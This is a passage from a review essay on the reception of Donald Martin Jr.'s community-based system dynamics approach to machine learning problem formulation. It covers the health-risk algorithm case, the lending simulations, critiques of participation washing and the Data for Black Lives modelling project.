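# Reception and critiques of Donald Martin Jr.'s community-based system dynamics approach to machine learning

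## What did Martin propose, and what did the first papers show?

Community-based system dynamics (CBSD) is a method for studying complicated social problems. The people who live with a problem learn to build causal models of it themselves, first as diagrams and often later as computer simulations. Researchers in public health, social work and ecology used CBSD before anyone applied it to computing. In 2020 Donald Martin Jr., a technical program manager at Google, and four co-authors proposed using it in machine learning, where software learns from past data to make predictions. They wanted the communities a prediction system would affect to help define the problem before engineers chose a model. Scholars of fairness and participatory design have since taken up the proposal, and most of the objections to it come from a wider argument about participation in machine learning.

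Martin joined Google's Trust & Safety organisation in 2017 to help the company understand the societal issues that affect its users, he told Jean-Baptiste in *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact*, an interview on a Google website. He later headed SCOUTS, a Google Research team that works on societal context. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) proposed the approach in May 2020 in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. Martin wrote the six-page paper with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Andrew Smart of Google, William Isaac of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Jill Kuhlberg of System Stars, from outside the company. They presented it at Machine Learning in Real Life, a workshop of the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations.

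The papers are about problem formulation, the first step of building a machine learning system, in which a team turns a goal into something a model can predict. For example, a hospital may want to help its sickest patients, but someone has to decide which column of numbers the model should predict.

### The health-risk algorithm

The paper's main case is a risk-scoring algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had audited it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment in a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients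 3.8.

The algorithm predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but spending was a misleading measure of how sick they were. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work and child care, and to distrust and bias in patients' dealings with doctors. Ranking patients by predicted spending therefore underestimated Black patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

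Martin and colleagues trace the error to a causal theory, their term for a person's or group's belief about what causes a problem. They find two such beliefs behind the algorithm. One is that special programmes for high-risk patients will lower overall costs. The other, which did not hold, is that patients with more complex needs will have spent more on care whatever their background, and that nothing else affects their spending. The second belief is easy to doubt once stated, but product managers, executives and analysts seldom put such beliefs into words, and they draw them from their own experience, which may not include being Black in the American health system. Martin and colleagues infer these beliefs from the choice of spending as the target, and do not report asking the developers what they believed.

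Their boldest claim is that equitable participation by African Americans with experience of the health system would probably have averted the outcome. This is plausible but untested, and some facts in the audit complicate it. Researchers had already known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients with the same needs. There were also reasons to predict cost, since the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. A community member could therefore have pointed out the spending gap without changing the decision to use cost.

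Obermeyer and colleagues made the first repair, also without a community workshop, by working with the manufacturer to replace the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had carried 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The new target cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This hardly refutes Martin's argument, because the audit came after health systems were already using the algorithm and relied on access that outside researchers rarely get. Participation at the start might have caught the error years earlier. Martin (2023), in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, made the claim more strongly, calling the gulf between developers' and communities' understanding "the root cause" of the bias, but gave no new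 evidence about how the developers had chosen the cost target.

### How a group builds a model

System dynamics models problems through feedback loops, accumulations and delays. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to explain why supply chains swung between glut and shortage, and found that managers were failing to account for the effects of their own decisions. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, a longer companion paper by Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues from June 2020, recounts critics' objection that Forrester's later model of cities reflected his and his collaborators' assumptions and neglected those of people who lived in cities. Practitioners responded by bringing groups into the modelling. Community-based system dynamics (CBSD) is a variant of that practice, and its standard text is a 2014 book by Peter Hovmand.

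The two 2020 papers refer readers to Hovmand for the practical exercises and give no numbered procedure, but the order of work is clear enough. A group starts by drawing a graph over time that shows the trend that worries it and the trend it would like to see. Practitioners call this graph the reference mode. A lender might plot profits where borrowers would plot their financial well-being, and the two graphs would lead to different models.

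Participants then say what they think drives the trend, and the group turns these theories into a causal loop diagram, a drawing of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, all else equal, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Two short parallel strokes mark a delay. The group includes every factor it thinks is relevant, even where nobody has data, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

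The next step is a stock and flow diagram, which is stricter. Rectangles stand for stocks, the things that accumulate, and pipes with valves stand for the flows that fill or drain them. Each flow needs an equation with values. Where no measurements exist, modellers can base values on the opinions of the people concerned, then rerun the model with a range of values to see how much the results depend on the guess. Participants compare the simulated curves with what they know, argue about the model's structure, and revise it. Martin and colleagues also accept sessions that produce only diagrams, without a simulation.

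### The lending example

Both papers illustrate the method with a lender that relies on credit scores. More loan defaults lower a group's average credit score, so the arrow from defaults to credit score carries a minus sign. A lower score leads to fewer loans received, then fewer borrowers, then fewer defaults. This is a balancing loop because it counteracts the initial change. Repayments form a reinforcing loop because they raise the average score, which brings more loans, more borrowers and more repayments.

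In the stock and flow version, borrowers are a stock. The companion paper gives the equation as an integral, which in yearly steps comes to this:

borrowers next year = borrowers now + new loans − paid off − defaulted

The number of borrowers who pay off their loans each year is the total number of borrowers multiplied by the probability of repayment and divided by the average loan term in years. In an invented example, a group has 2,000 borrowers, a repayment probability of 0.8 and four-year loans, so 400 people pay off their loans in the first year (2,000 × 0.8 ÷ 4) and 100 default (2,000 × 0.2 ÷ 4). The lender makes 500 new loans that year. With the balancing loop added, each default lowers the group's average score enough that the lender makes one fewer new loan every year from the next year on. For simplicity, repayments don't affect the score here.

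| Year | Borrowers at start | New loans | Paid off | Defaulted | Borrowers at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 300 | 380 | 95 | 1,725 |

The loop causes the group to lose 275 borrowers in two years, when it would otherwise stay at 2,000 indefinitely. Defaults begin to fall because fewer people have loans, although each borrower is as likely to default as before. A lender looking only at the number of defaults might take that for good news. Data from the first year alone would not have shown any of this.

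Martin and colleagues ran a fuller model over 20 simulated years. Its two groups both started with an average credit score of 550 and differed only in their probability of repayment, which was 0.8 for Group A and 0.6 for Group B. At year 10, the lender either halved the credit score needed for a loan or gave people with lower scores longer to repay. Profits rose by almost the same amount under both policies, but their effects on credit scores differed. The lower threshold raised Group A's average and widened the gap between the groups, while longer repayment terms raised both averages, especially Group B's.

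The authors explain the difference through defaults. A lower threshold brings in more borrowers whose chance of repaying has not changed, so defaults multiply, each with a heavy penalty. Longer terms slow the defaults and give people time to build up a score. The example shows that two policies that look identical on a profit chart can affect borrowers differently. It is weaker as a case against the lower threshold, because scores under that policy were almost the same as with no intervention, and most of the widening in the gap occurred without it. The authors also chose the model's structure and values themselves, as an illustration, so the simulation is evidence about system dynamics but not about what a community would add to it.

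### How CBSD differs from other causal methods

Fairness researchers in 2020 already had causal tools, including structural causal models, which write each variable as a function of its causes, and causal Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to a graph of causes and effects. In fairness work, both usually take the form of graphs whose arrows never lead back to where they started. A modeller can represent feedback in such a graph by copying every variable for each moment in time, but causal loop diagrams are designed mainly to show feedback. Martin and colleagues also note that system dynamics has established practices for building a model in a group, whereas one analyst can use the older tools alone.

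The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discussed the same health algorithm in a February 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Like Martin, Kusner and Loftus wanted developers to work with the people an algorithm is likely to affect, and they described causal models that follow a decision's consequences far into the future. But they recommended this partnership alongside a causal model, whereas in CBSD the community's modelling is the method.

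That also separates CBSD from much participatory work inside system dynamics, where outsiders define a problem and then convene people, whom Martin and colleagues call informants, to supply information about it. CBSD is meant to leave a community able to use the tools on its own, partly because people who understand the notation can check whether a diagram shows what they meant. Applied studies outside computing describe the method in similar terms. *Using a community-based system dynamics approach for understanding inclusion and wellbeing*, a study of children with disabilities in an East African refugee camp, stresses building stakeholders' capabilities, and *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries* treats participants as experts on how the food system works.

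Martin reports that groups have learned the basics of system dynamics and begun drawing causal loop diagrams within two hours. This is encouraging, but drawing a first diagram takes far less skill than building a simulation independently. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems*, a study that used a related form of group modelling, includes the warning that system dynamics can take a lot of time and resources and still produce models too theoretical to act on.

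In the May paper, Martin and colleagues report no community workshop, no machine learning system built from a community's model, and no comparison between CBSD and another way of formulating a problem. According to Jean-Baptiste, Martin had helped organise a CBSD workshop at the January 2019 Data for Black Lives conference, but the paper does not draw on it. As evidence, the paper cites CBSD's record in fields such as maternal health, food supply and mental health care in Afghanistan. That record is a fair reason to think communities can build useful models, but in May 2020 there were no data on whether seeing such a model would lead an engineering team to pick a better prediction target.

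### The companion paper's three tools

The June paper makes CBSD part of a larger scheme. The scheme's first tool is a model of societal context, the social, cultural, historical, political and economic circumstances in which people build and use a system. Martin and colleagues treat society as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts keep adjusting to each other, so that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts alone. They sort its contents into agents, precepts and artifacts. Agents are those who act, and can be people, institutions or even machine learning systems. Precepts are the internal rules and beliefs that drive and limit what agents do. Artifacts are the results of agents' behaviour, such as laws, data and products, and they influence precepts in turn, forming a feedback loop.

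In the health case, the developers were agents, their belief that sicker people always spend more was a precept, and the algorithm was an artifact. The authors focus on four kinds of precept: perceived needs, perceived problems, causal theories, and goals and strategies. In their account, every causal theory is incomplete, an executive's as much as a patient's, because no agent can see the whole system. This is the theoretical argument for bringing in more people, but the authors give little attention to its limit. Combining several partial theories may produce a fuller one, but it may also produce a disagreement over whose theory a company should act on, which can't be settled by drawing a diagram.

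The second tool, collaborative causal theory formation, is the ability to draw out, compare and combine the causal theories of people who fund a product, build it, use it or are indirectly affected by it, such as the family of someone under arrest. The third tool is CBSD, the method Martin and his co-authors prefer for doing this. They use it to address three weaknesses in product development: teams do not think in terms of systems, they leave their causal theories unstated, and they exclude vulnerable groups from the earliest stage. They also name a fourth weakness, the lack of diversity among the people who fund and own products, but consider it beyond the paper's scope.

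They recommend adding group model-building sessions to the short planning sprints in which companies conceive products. The resulting diagrams would feed into the requirements document, and so influence the choice of data and model. Short sprints are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where building a community's skills takes time and product teams should expect "a painstaking journey". They also don't explain how a global company could do this at scale.

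They do acknowledge that a successful model, by recording precisely where a marginalised group is vulnerable, could help someone exploit that group. They respond that companies must work with communities as partners and not mine them for data, but they propose no way to hold a company to this, such as giving a community the right to withdraw its model.

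## How have other scholars used and cited the method?

The 2020 papers proposed the method without a worked case in machine learning, so its standing depends a good deal on whether anyone has since supplied one. Later scholars mostly mention it in passing, in lists of ways to involve the public in AI, and very few discuss it at length. A brief literature search found no machine learning project in which people outside Martin's circle used CBSD, though it could have missed projects inside companies or in medical journals.

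### System dynamics modellers

*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg and colleagues, 2023), which looks at algorithms for health diagnosis, is the nearest thing to an application. It is not an independent test of the method, because Jill Kuhlberg had co-written the May 2020 paper and Martin himself posted the new one online. The work had already won an honourable mention at the 2020 International System Dynamics Conference, so modellers took the idea seriously early on.

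Other evidence that scholars have taken up the method is weaker. The abstract of a 2021 conference talk, *Applying Community Based System Dynamics (CBSD) during the Product Development Process*, repeats several sentences of the May 2020 abstract almost word for word, so the talk probably came from the same group. In an online toolkit entry, *Applying community-based system dynamics to combat AI bias*, McMaster University recommends a talk by Martin to learners who already know some system dynamics.

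Chris Lam, an outsider who works on the same problem, mentions Martin in one sentence of *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), noting that Martin has also modelled AI bias with CBSD. The paper, which Lam presented at the 2025 system dynamics conference, argues that people disagree over whether an algorithm is fair because they disagree about where bias enters the process that produces the data.

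In Lam's basic graph of lending, race affects creditworthiness, which can't be observed directly. Creditworthiness affects both the data a lender holds, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower defaults. The model turns the data into a decision. Someone who blames unfair circumstances for racial gaps in creditworthiness will think a race-blind model passes on past discrimination, while someone who attributes the gaps to borrowers' own behaviour will see a correction for race as reverse discrimination. They could want opposite policies even with the same data and model. Lam adds a causal loop diagram to explain how disparities sustain themselves.

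Lam and Martin both think that people build causal beliefs into algorithms without stating them, and both use system dynamics to model feedback. But Lam derives the graphs from first principles, with help from psychology and sociology, and offers them to policymakers of the left and right. In CBSD, the people affected would draw the graphs. Lam has in effect adopted Martin's modelling idea without the community participation. Lam's political framing also suggests that participants in a CBSD workshop may hold different causal theories for ideological reasons, in which case a shared diagram may not settle their disagreement.

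### Where CBSD fits among kinds of participation

Two of Martin's co-authors, William Isaac and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, later helped write one of the main critical reviews of participation in AI, *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). It cites the May 2020 paper twice, both times in a list. One list is of alternative design toolkits and processes. The other is of public consultation methods, where the approach appears as "joint problem formulation" beside citizens' juries. This is partly self-assessment, and the other authors also had ties to Martin's employer, since six of the seven worked at Google or DeepMind and Abeba Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern. The review is still sceptical. Birhane and colleagues warn readers against confusing participation with consultation, which makes it a little awkward that they list CBSD as a consultation method.

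Birhane and colleagues base their scepticism about participation on its history. Scandinavian researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to give workers more say over new technology. American corporations adopted participatory design in the same decades mainly to make better office products at lower cost, whether or not participants benefited. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators had ruled through local chiefs, which made an imposed government appear to have local consent. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation can easily leave the balance of power unchanged.

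They sort current practice into three overlapping modes, according to its purpose:

- Participation for algorithmic performance improvement recruits people to make a dataset or model better, for instance by labelling data. Developers fix the tasks in advance, and participants may never learn what the system is for.
- Participation for process improvement covers co-design, focus groups and user research. Participants can influence how a product turns out, but its designers set the boundaries, and whether it should exist is not open to discussion.
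- Participation for collective exploration organises a project around a community's own needs. Members help make decisions throughout and can abandon the product. It is slow and expensive, and the authors think it is rare in AI partly because the field prizes speed and benchmark results.

Birhane and colleagues use a Māori language project in New Zealand as their example of collective exploration. Over ten days in 2018, the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. It then refused to share the recordings with companies and set up rules to keep control of them. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages, also let participants shape the research at every level, and produced 46 translation benchmarks. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could still take the results and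 profit from them, so even a project that participants run themselves needs some control over how its output is used.

They do not place CBSD in any of the three modes. Its workshop method looks like collective exploration, because participants choose the trend that worries them, build the model and are meant to keep the skills afterwards. But the setting Martin proposed for it does not resemble collective exploration, because he and his colleagues want to help design fairer products based on machine learning, and the sessions would feed into a company's requirements document. Martin and colleagues complain that teams have often chosen machine learning before they study the problem, but they include no step at which participants can reject it. If a group of patients drew a diagram in which transport to the clinic mattered far more than anyone's risk score, the company would still decide whether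 to build the score.

CBSD as Martin proposed it for companies is therefore process improvement, though at an unusually early stage. It would become collective exploration if a community group convened the sessions, kept the model and could reject the product.

Birhane and colleagues also list 17 questions for anyone planning a participatory project, and several apply directly to CBSD. One is whether participants can question the existence of the product, and the 2020 papers make no provision for this. Another is what participants own and how they benefit. CBSD offers them skills, but Martin and colleagues do not settle who owns the finished model. A third is whether the engagement is a one-off or will recur, which is unclear from Martin's plan to fit CBSD into product sprints. CBSD does best on timing, since it brings people in before a team has chosen its data or its prediction target.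 Another of the 17 questions is whether participants can reopen earlier decisions, and it is less clear that CBSD would let them do so if the company had made a decision before they joined.

Birhane and colleagues note in their review that the benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may undervalue them. This is a fair defence of CBSD's aim of building a community's skills, but a weaker one of Martin's claim about the health-risk algorithm. Researchers could test that kind of claim by comparing the prediction targets that teams choose with and without a community's model.

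### Research on problem formulation

A later survey supports Martin's complaint that researchers neglect problem formulation. For *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Black, Naidu and colleagues screened about 1,000 fairness papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and kept about 300 on a particular stage of building a system. Most of the effort had gone into statistical modelling. They list problem formulation among the understudied stages, and suspect that researchers avoid it because it offers fewer chances for new quantitative results.

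The survey does not cite Martin, although his proposal is about exactly this gap. This is probably because the search covered the main conferences and highly cited work, and his was a six-page workshop paper. Still, its omission from a survey of this size suggests that the proposal had limited reach.

Black and colleagues instead suggest that teams test several possible prediction targets for bias before choosing one, and check whether a target tracks related outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared spending with chronic illness. A technical team can run these tests without a workshop, but they only work if someone has thought of the right outcome to compare and has data on it. A community's causal diagram could help identify that outcome, so the two approaches are more compatible than they appear from their separate literatures.

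The same survey includes a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, teams had half an hour to define a prediction task, describe a harm and suggest a cause and a remedy. Some members of the organ transplant team confused who *should* receive an organ with who *would* receive one. The housing team named price discrepancies as the harm but didn't say who would suffer from them. These mistakes support Martin's view that technical training prepares people poorly to formulate problems. They don't show that community members would do better, because the exercise involved only students.

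### What participants get to decide

Even projects that call themselves participatory seldom involve people in the stage Martin singled out. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) coded 80 papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. They drew on nine traditions, from user-centred design to deliberative democracy, to build a framework of four questions: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, and what form participation takes. For each question, they placed projects on a scale from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the process.

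| What the projects did | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Let project leads choose the participants | 74 |
| Elicited preferences or values, for example by survey or interview | 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took participants' input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
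| Involved community members throughout the project | 3 |
| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 did so only once. So a team typically decided what the system was for, then asked people what they wanted and used the answers to improve the interface. A patient in such a project might help improve the screen that displays a risk score without learning that the score predicts spending.

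The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Delgado and colleagues acknowledge, they selected papers about AI systems, and a community that persuaded a team not to use AI would have left no system to write about. One of the 80 papers, a child welfare study, has a title that begins "Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems", so its participants may well have discussed doing without AI. The figure of eight for scope and purpose is better evidence, since the selection did not exclude such projects. But Delgado and colleagues drew mainly on computing conferences and left out reports from policy institutes, where community-led work might be more common. Their corpus also stops at 2022, and practice may have changed since.

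Martin's paper is not among the 80 entries in Delgado and colleagues' appendix. They cite it only in their introduction, in a list of works arguing for participation, and they excluded papers that called for participation without describing a design project. More significantly, none of the 80 entries lists system dynamics among its methods, which are mostly workshops, interviews and prototype tests.

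The researchers also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, most of them academics, about why their projects had turned out this way. Many had wanted to give participants more power but had scaled back. One described targets and performance indicators that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", and had to fight management to get participants' interests included. Academics blamed short grants, semester-long projects and the pressure to publish. Another interviewee said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that token participation can harm the people involved or crowd out something better.

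Teams often used proxies because they were short of time. In some projects, teachers stood in for children, actors for patients, and a technology company's employees for their own demographic groups. Other teams left contact with participants to user experience specialists, so the people designing the algorithm hardly met the participants. A few asked participants to train a model of their own preferences, which then voted on their behalf. In one such project, on allocating resources, participants' priorities had shifted by the end, and the interviewee compared modelling them to hitting a moving target.

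Stand-ins would defeat the purpose of CBSD, which relies on people's own experience of a problem. The method is more exposed to the other two substitutions, because someone has to run the workshops and carry the results to the engineers, and a company could keep using a finished simulation as a proxy for the group long after the workshops end. Participants can at least read a causal loop diagram and say where it is out of date, which is much harder with a trained model of their preferences, but they can do so only if the company invites them back.

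## Is the method open to the charge of participation washing?

Two months after Martin and his co-authors proposed CBSD for machine learning, Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano cited the proposal in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), a short critique of participation in the field. They warned against "participation-washing", which means presenting a process as participatory when the people taking part have little influence over it or when it exploits them. Sloane and her colleagues wrote for a workshop whose organisers wanted machine learning to become more participatory, and they shared that goal, but they thought researchers were about to repeat mistakes that other fields had made.

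### Three kinds of participation

Sloane and colleagues take their precedents from outside computing. International development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Companies invite users to "co-creation" sessions to get product ideas. In architecture and urban planning, meetings with stakeholders often lend legitimacy to unjust plans. Where cities require a workshop before they approve a project, experts may hold one and ignore what people tell them.

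The critique divides participation in machine learning into work, consultation and justice, with a recommendation for each. Participation as work is the labour of everyone who helps to produce a system, often without knowing it. Examples include labelling the ImageNet pictures used to train image recognition and picking out photos online to prove you are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask these people for consent, let them opt out and pay those who take part. The revised version, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) published under the same title, adds the case of Google, Martin's employer, which sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from people in minority groups in exchange for nominal rewards.

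In participation as consultation, designers ask stakeholders for their views during short, episodic projects such as workshops, design sprints or hackathons. Companies may avoid longer projects because of the cost or to protect their intellectual property, and the experts in charge often don't know how to run the process or whom to invite. Sloane and colleagues recommend designing each consultation for its own setting and keeping a record that others can learn from.

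Participation as justice means genuine, long-term partnerships built on trust and mutual benefit. The 2022 version puts more emphasis on purpose and describes partners who want to address the structural causes of harm, for example by creating ways for people to seek recourse. The examples include participatory action research, disability activism and a Brooklyn tenants' association that opposed its landlord's plan for facial recognition. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can form such partnerships. They call design justice in a corporate setting almost an oxymoron and warn that a company can adopt the language of justice without practicing it.

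### The citation of Martin

Both versions of the critique mention Martin only at the start of the consultation category, where they cite the May 2020 paper with a "cf." before describing the "episodic, short-term projects" that make up the category. They do not discuss CBSD, explain why it belongs under consultation or accuse Martin of participation washing.

Even the "cf." is ambiguous, because careful writers use it to mean "compare" and point to a contrasting work, but many academics use it to mean "see". Most readers will probably take Martin's paper as an example of consultation, since the citation directly follows that category's name. The critique is therefore weak evidence against CBSD, although the critique's categories are still useful for testing the method.

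There is a good case for classing the method as consultation. Martin and colleagues do not promise participants pay, ownership or a veto, and their plan to add modelling sessions to product sprints matches one of the formats that Sloane and colleagues list under consultation. In his 2019 interview with Jean-Baptiste, Martin similarly said that communities' models could be valuable sources of "user need data" for product managers.

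One argument against the charge is that CBSD involves participants early. In an article for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, Bondre reads Sloane and colleagues' consultation as asking for input only after developers have framed the problem and chosen an approach. On this reading CBSD isn't consultation, because participants help to frame the problem. Bondre adds that people can only really refuse a technology if they are involved from the problem definition onwards. But Sloane and colleagues say that consultation can happen "at various stages of the process", so an early start doesn't exempt CBSD under their definition. Early involvement also makes refusal possible only if someone has agreed to accept a refusal.

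A better argument is that CBSD aims to leave communities able to build their own models. Sloane and colleagues list community capacity building under justice, and a group that can model its own problems may use the skill against the company that taught it. CBSD also deals with structural causes, which the 2022 definition of justice emphasises. However, it offers no recourse, and a community can keep its new skills long after the company has stopped responding to it. The placement is fair if CBSD is a step in a product sprint, but much less fair if a community practises it over several years.

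### Influence over the model and over the product

The planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation helps to separate these uses. It has eight rungs, ranked by how much power citizens have. As *The Right to AI* (2025) describes it, the ladder starts with manipulation and therapy, which give participants no real influence. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called these tokenism. Partnership is near the top, below citizen control. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's statement that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

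Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, used the ladder to analyse recent participatory work on AI. Most of it informed or consulted people, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. They also found that authors often make it hard to tell how much power participants had. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly places surveys and one-off consultations in the tokenistic middle of the ladder if they create no enforceable rights of influence.

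CBSD can give participants different levels of influence over the model and the product. They may be partners in building the model, since they can change what it is about and what goes into it. But the 2020 papers offer them at most consultation on the product, because nothing obliges the company to follow the model. Describing only their influence over the model would overstate how much say the method gives them.

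### The Data for Black Lives project

Martin does not appear to have answered Sloane and colleagues by name. The longer companion paper came out in June 2020, a month before their critique, so it cannot be a reply. Two of his co-authors, Isaac and Prabhakaran, wrote a review with Birhane that cites the critique and repeats its warning. In his 2023 article, Martin calls for "participatory, non-extractive methods" of drawing on community expertise. This is close to the critics' vocabulary, but he doesn't say what makes a method non-extractive. He also acknowledges that how to elicit communities' causal theories "ethically and equitably" is an open question.

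The closest practical reply is a project with members of Data for Black Lives, a group of activists, organisers and engineers who want data science to improve Black people's lives. This project also began before the critique. Martin had attended the group's first conference, and its co-founder Yeshimabeit Milner agreed to let him organise a system dynamics workshop at the second. Community organisers persuaded his team that the teachers should share the attendees' experiences, so in November 2018 the team held a learning lab for about 15 people, including Google employees. The lab's participants then planned and delivered the workshop.

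Seventy people attended the workshop in January 2019, and ten community facilitators led small groups in modelling the racial wealth gap. Google sponsored the workshop and was the conference's lead sponsor. The company also got some publicity, as Jean-Baptiste's interview about the workshop ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Google.

Sloane and colleagues name Data for Black Lives as an example of participation as justice. This helps Martin's case a little, since he chose to work with a group his critics admire. But the example refers to the group's own activism, and sponsoring the group's conference does not make a company as independent as the group.

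Some attendees wanted to continue, and from September 2019 to January 2020 they met by video to study racial bias in health algorithms. In a paper dated June 2020, Kuhlberg and colleagues give an unusually clear account of who did what in the project. Between two and six participants joined each of the four 90-minute community calls. Eight people took part in all, and only one attended every call. The participants worked in fields such as education, environmental justice and public health. The organisers did not record participants' race, which is a strange omission in a project about racial bias.

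Three organisers, a Black woman, a White woman and a White man, built the simulation in separate calls between the meetings. They chose the stocks, wrote the equations and set the starting values, then brought each version back for discussion. Martin's 2023 article describes CBSD as a way for communities to model their problems "directly without intermediaries", which may be the aim, but in this project the three organisers acted as intermediaries.

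### What participants changed

Participants still changed the model. Following news coverage of the issue, the organisers started with a graph of how accurately an algorithm detects a disease. Kuhlberg and colleagues sum up the objection to the early versions as "Where are the people?" On the first call, participants replaced accuracy with the share of people with a disease who get effective treatment.

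A discussion of how stocks fill and drain, using the example of a bathtub, soon turned to historical trauma. The organisers responded by making trust in medical care depend on two stocks of memory, one of successful treatments and one of deaths that people blamed on poor care. Drawing on participants' experience that bad events stay with people longer, the organisers assumed that a death takes twice as long to forget as a successful treatment. They ran the model separately for Black and White Americans, and gave Black Americans a larger initial memory of deaths and lower trust. The group had agreed that deaths connected with research such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, did not reduce everyone's trust equally.

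The organisers then simulated several policies over 20 years. Raising the screening rate by 15% increased the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%. The algorithm still missed some of the people it screened, and their deaths added to the memories that kept trust low. A campaign to make successful treatments more memorable did about as well, but it raised trust much more and its benefits were still growing at the end.

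In the simulation, developers did less good by collecting training data for each racial group until the algorithm worked well enough for that group than by using average performance across both groups, even though the first policy sounds fair. Developers learn about a missed diagnosis only if the patient comes back, and patients with less trust in medicine are less likely to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm misses 20 sick patients in one group and 30 in another. If 90% of the first group's missed patients return but only 40% of the second's, developers will count 18 errors in the first group and 12 in the second. They will conclude that the algorithm works better for the second group and stop collecting that group's data too soon.

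An engineering team could use that warning, and could easily miss it if it looked only at its own error counts. The warning is still a hypothesis, because the model had no historical trend to match, and Kuhlberg and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is sensitive to how they represented trust. They also think it optimistic to assume that developers monitor an algorithm after release and keep improving it.

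In 2023 Martin presented a causal loop diagram from the project as an explanation of the "data gap", the shortage of medical training data from marginalised groups. In his account, trust matters most because it increases screening, which generates data. The original model covered data collection, and Martin is an author of the paper about it. But participants had moved the focus from the algorithm to treatment, and the paper's abstract stresses that better algorithms alone would achieve little for some groups. Martin's summary moves the emphasis back to what a company building diagnostic tools needs. This shows how a sponsor can reinterpret a community's model after the calls have ended, but it is far from proof of participation washing.

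Some of Birhane and colleagues' questions for participatory projects, applied here to the project, give a mixed result.

| Question | What Kuhlberg and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Could participants change earlier decisions? | Yes, they replaced the organisers' choice of problem on the first call |
| Did the project treat distrust as having historical causes? | Yes, the memory of past deaths is central to the model |
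| Could participants question whether a product should exist? | They could criticise algorithms in general, but there was no specific product to reject |
| What did participants own, and how did they benefit? | They practised system dynamics; the paper does not mention pay or ownership |
| Was it a one-off? | No, but the calls ended after five months |

The paper thanks the participants by name, but none of them is among its four authors, and anyone who wants the model's full documentation has to ask the authors. The paper also doesn't say whether participants were paid, which matters because Sloane and colleagues conclude that all participation in design is work. Neither Kuhlberg and colleagues nor Martin reports that any product changed because of the model. The project gave a few people real influence over a piece of research, which is better than most consultation, but it didn't test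 whether Google would give them influence over anything it sells.

### Can a shared diagram hide disagreement?

Sloane and colleagues describe one tradition of participatory design that brings stakeholders together to reach agreement, and another that values friction and dissent. They do not apply the distinction to CBSD, but someone from the second tradition could object that producing a single diagram makes a group seem more united than it is.

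Suppose half of a group blames low screening rates on distrust of doctors, and the other half blames clinics that close before people finish work. Everyone can approve a diagram that includes both causes and still disagree about what to fix. A company could then pick the cause that suits it and say the community had identified that cause.

Researchers' own descriptions of CBSD give the objection some force. Martin and colleagues define the method as a way for communities to develop "a shared understanding" of complex systems. Researchers outside computing describe it in similar terms. *Increasing school attendance and retention in refugee settings* (2026) describes scripted activities and dialogue meant to create shared understanding. *Structures and systems that promote nutrition security and climate adaptation* (2025), a CBSD study in Puerto Rico, presents its result as one map of how stakeholders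 "collectively think".

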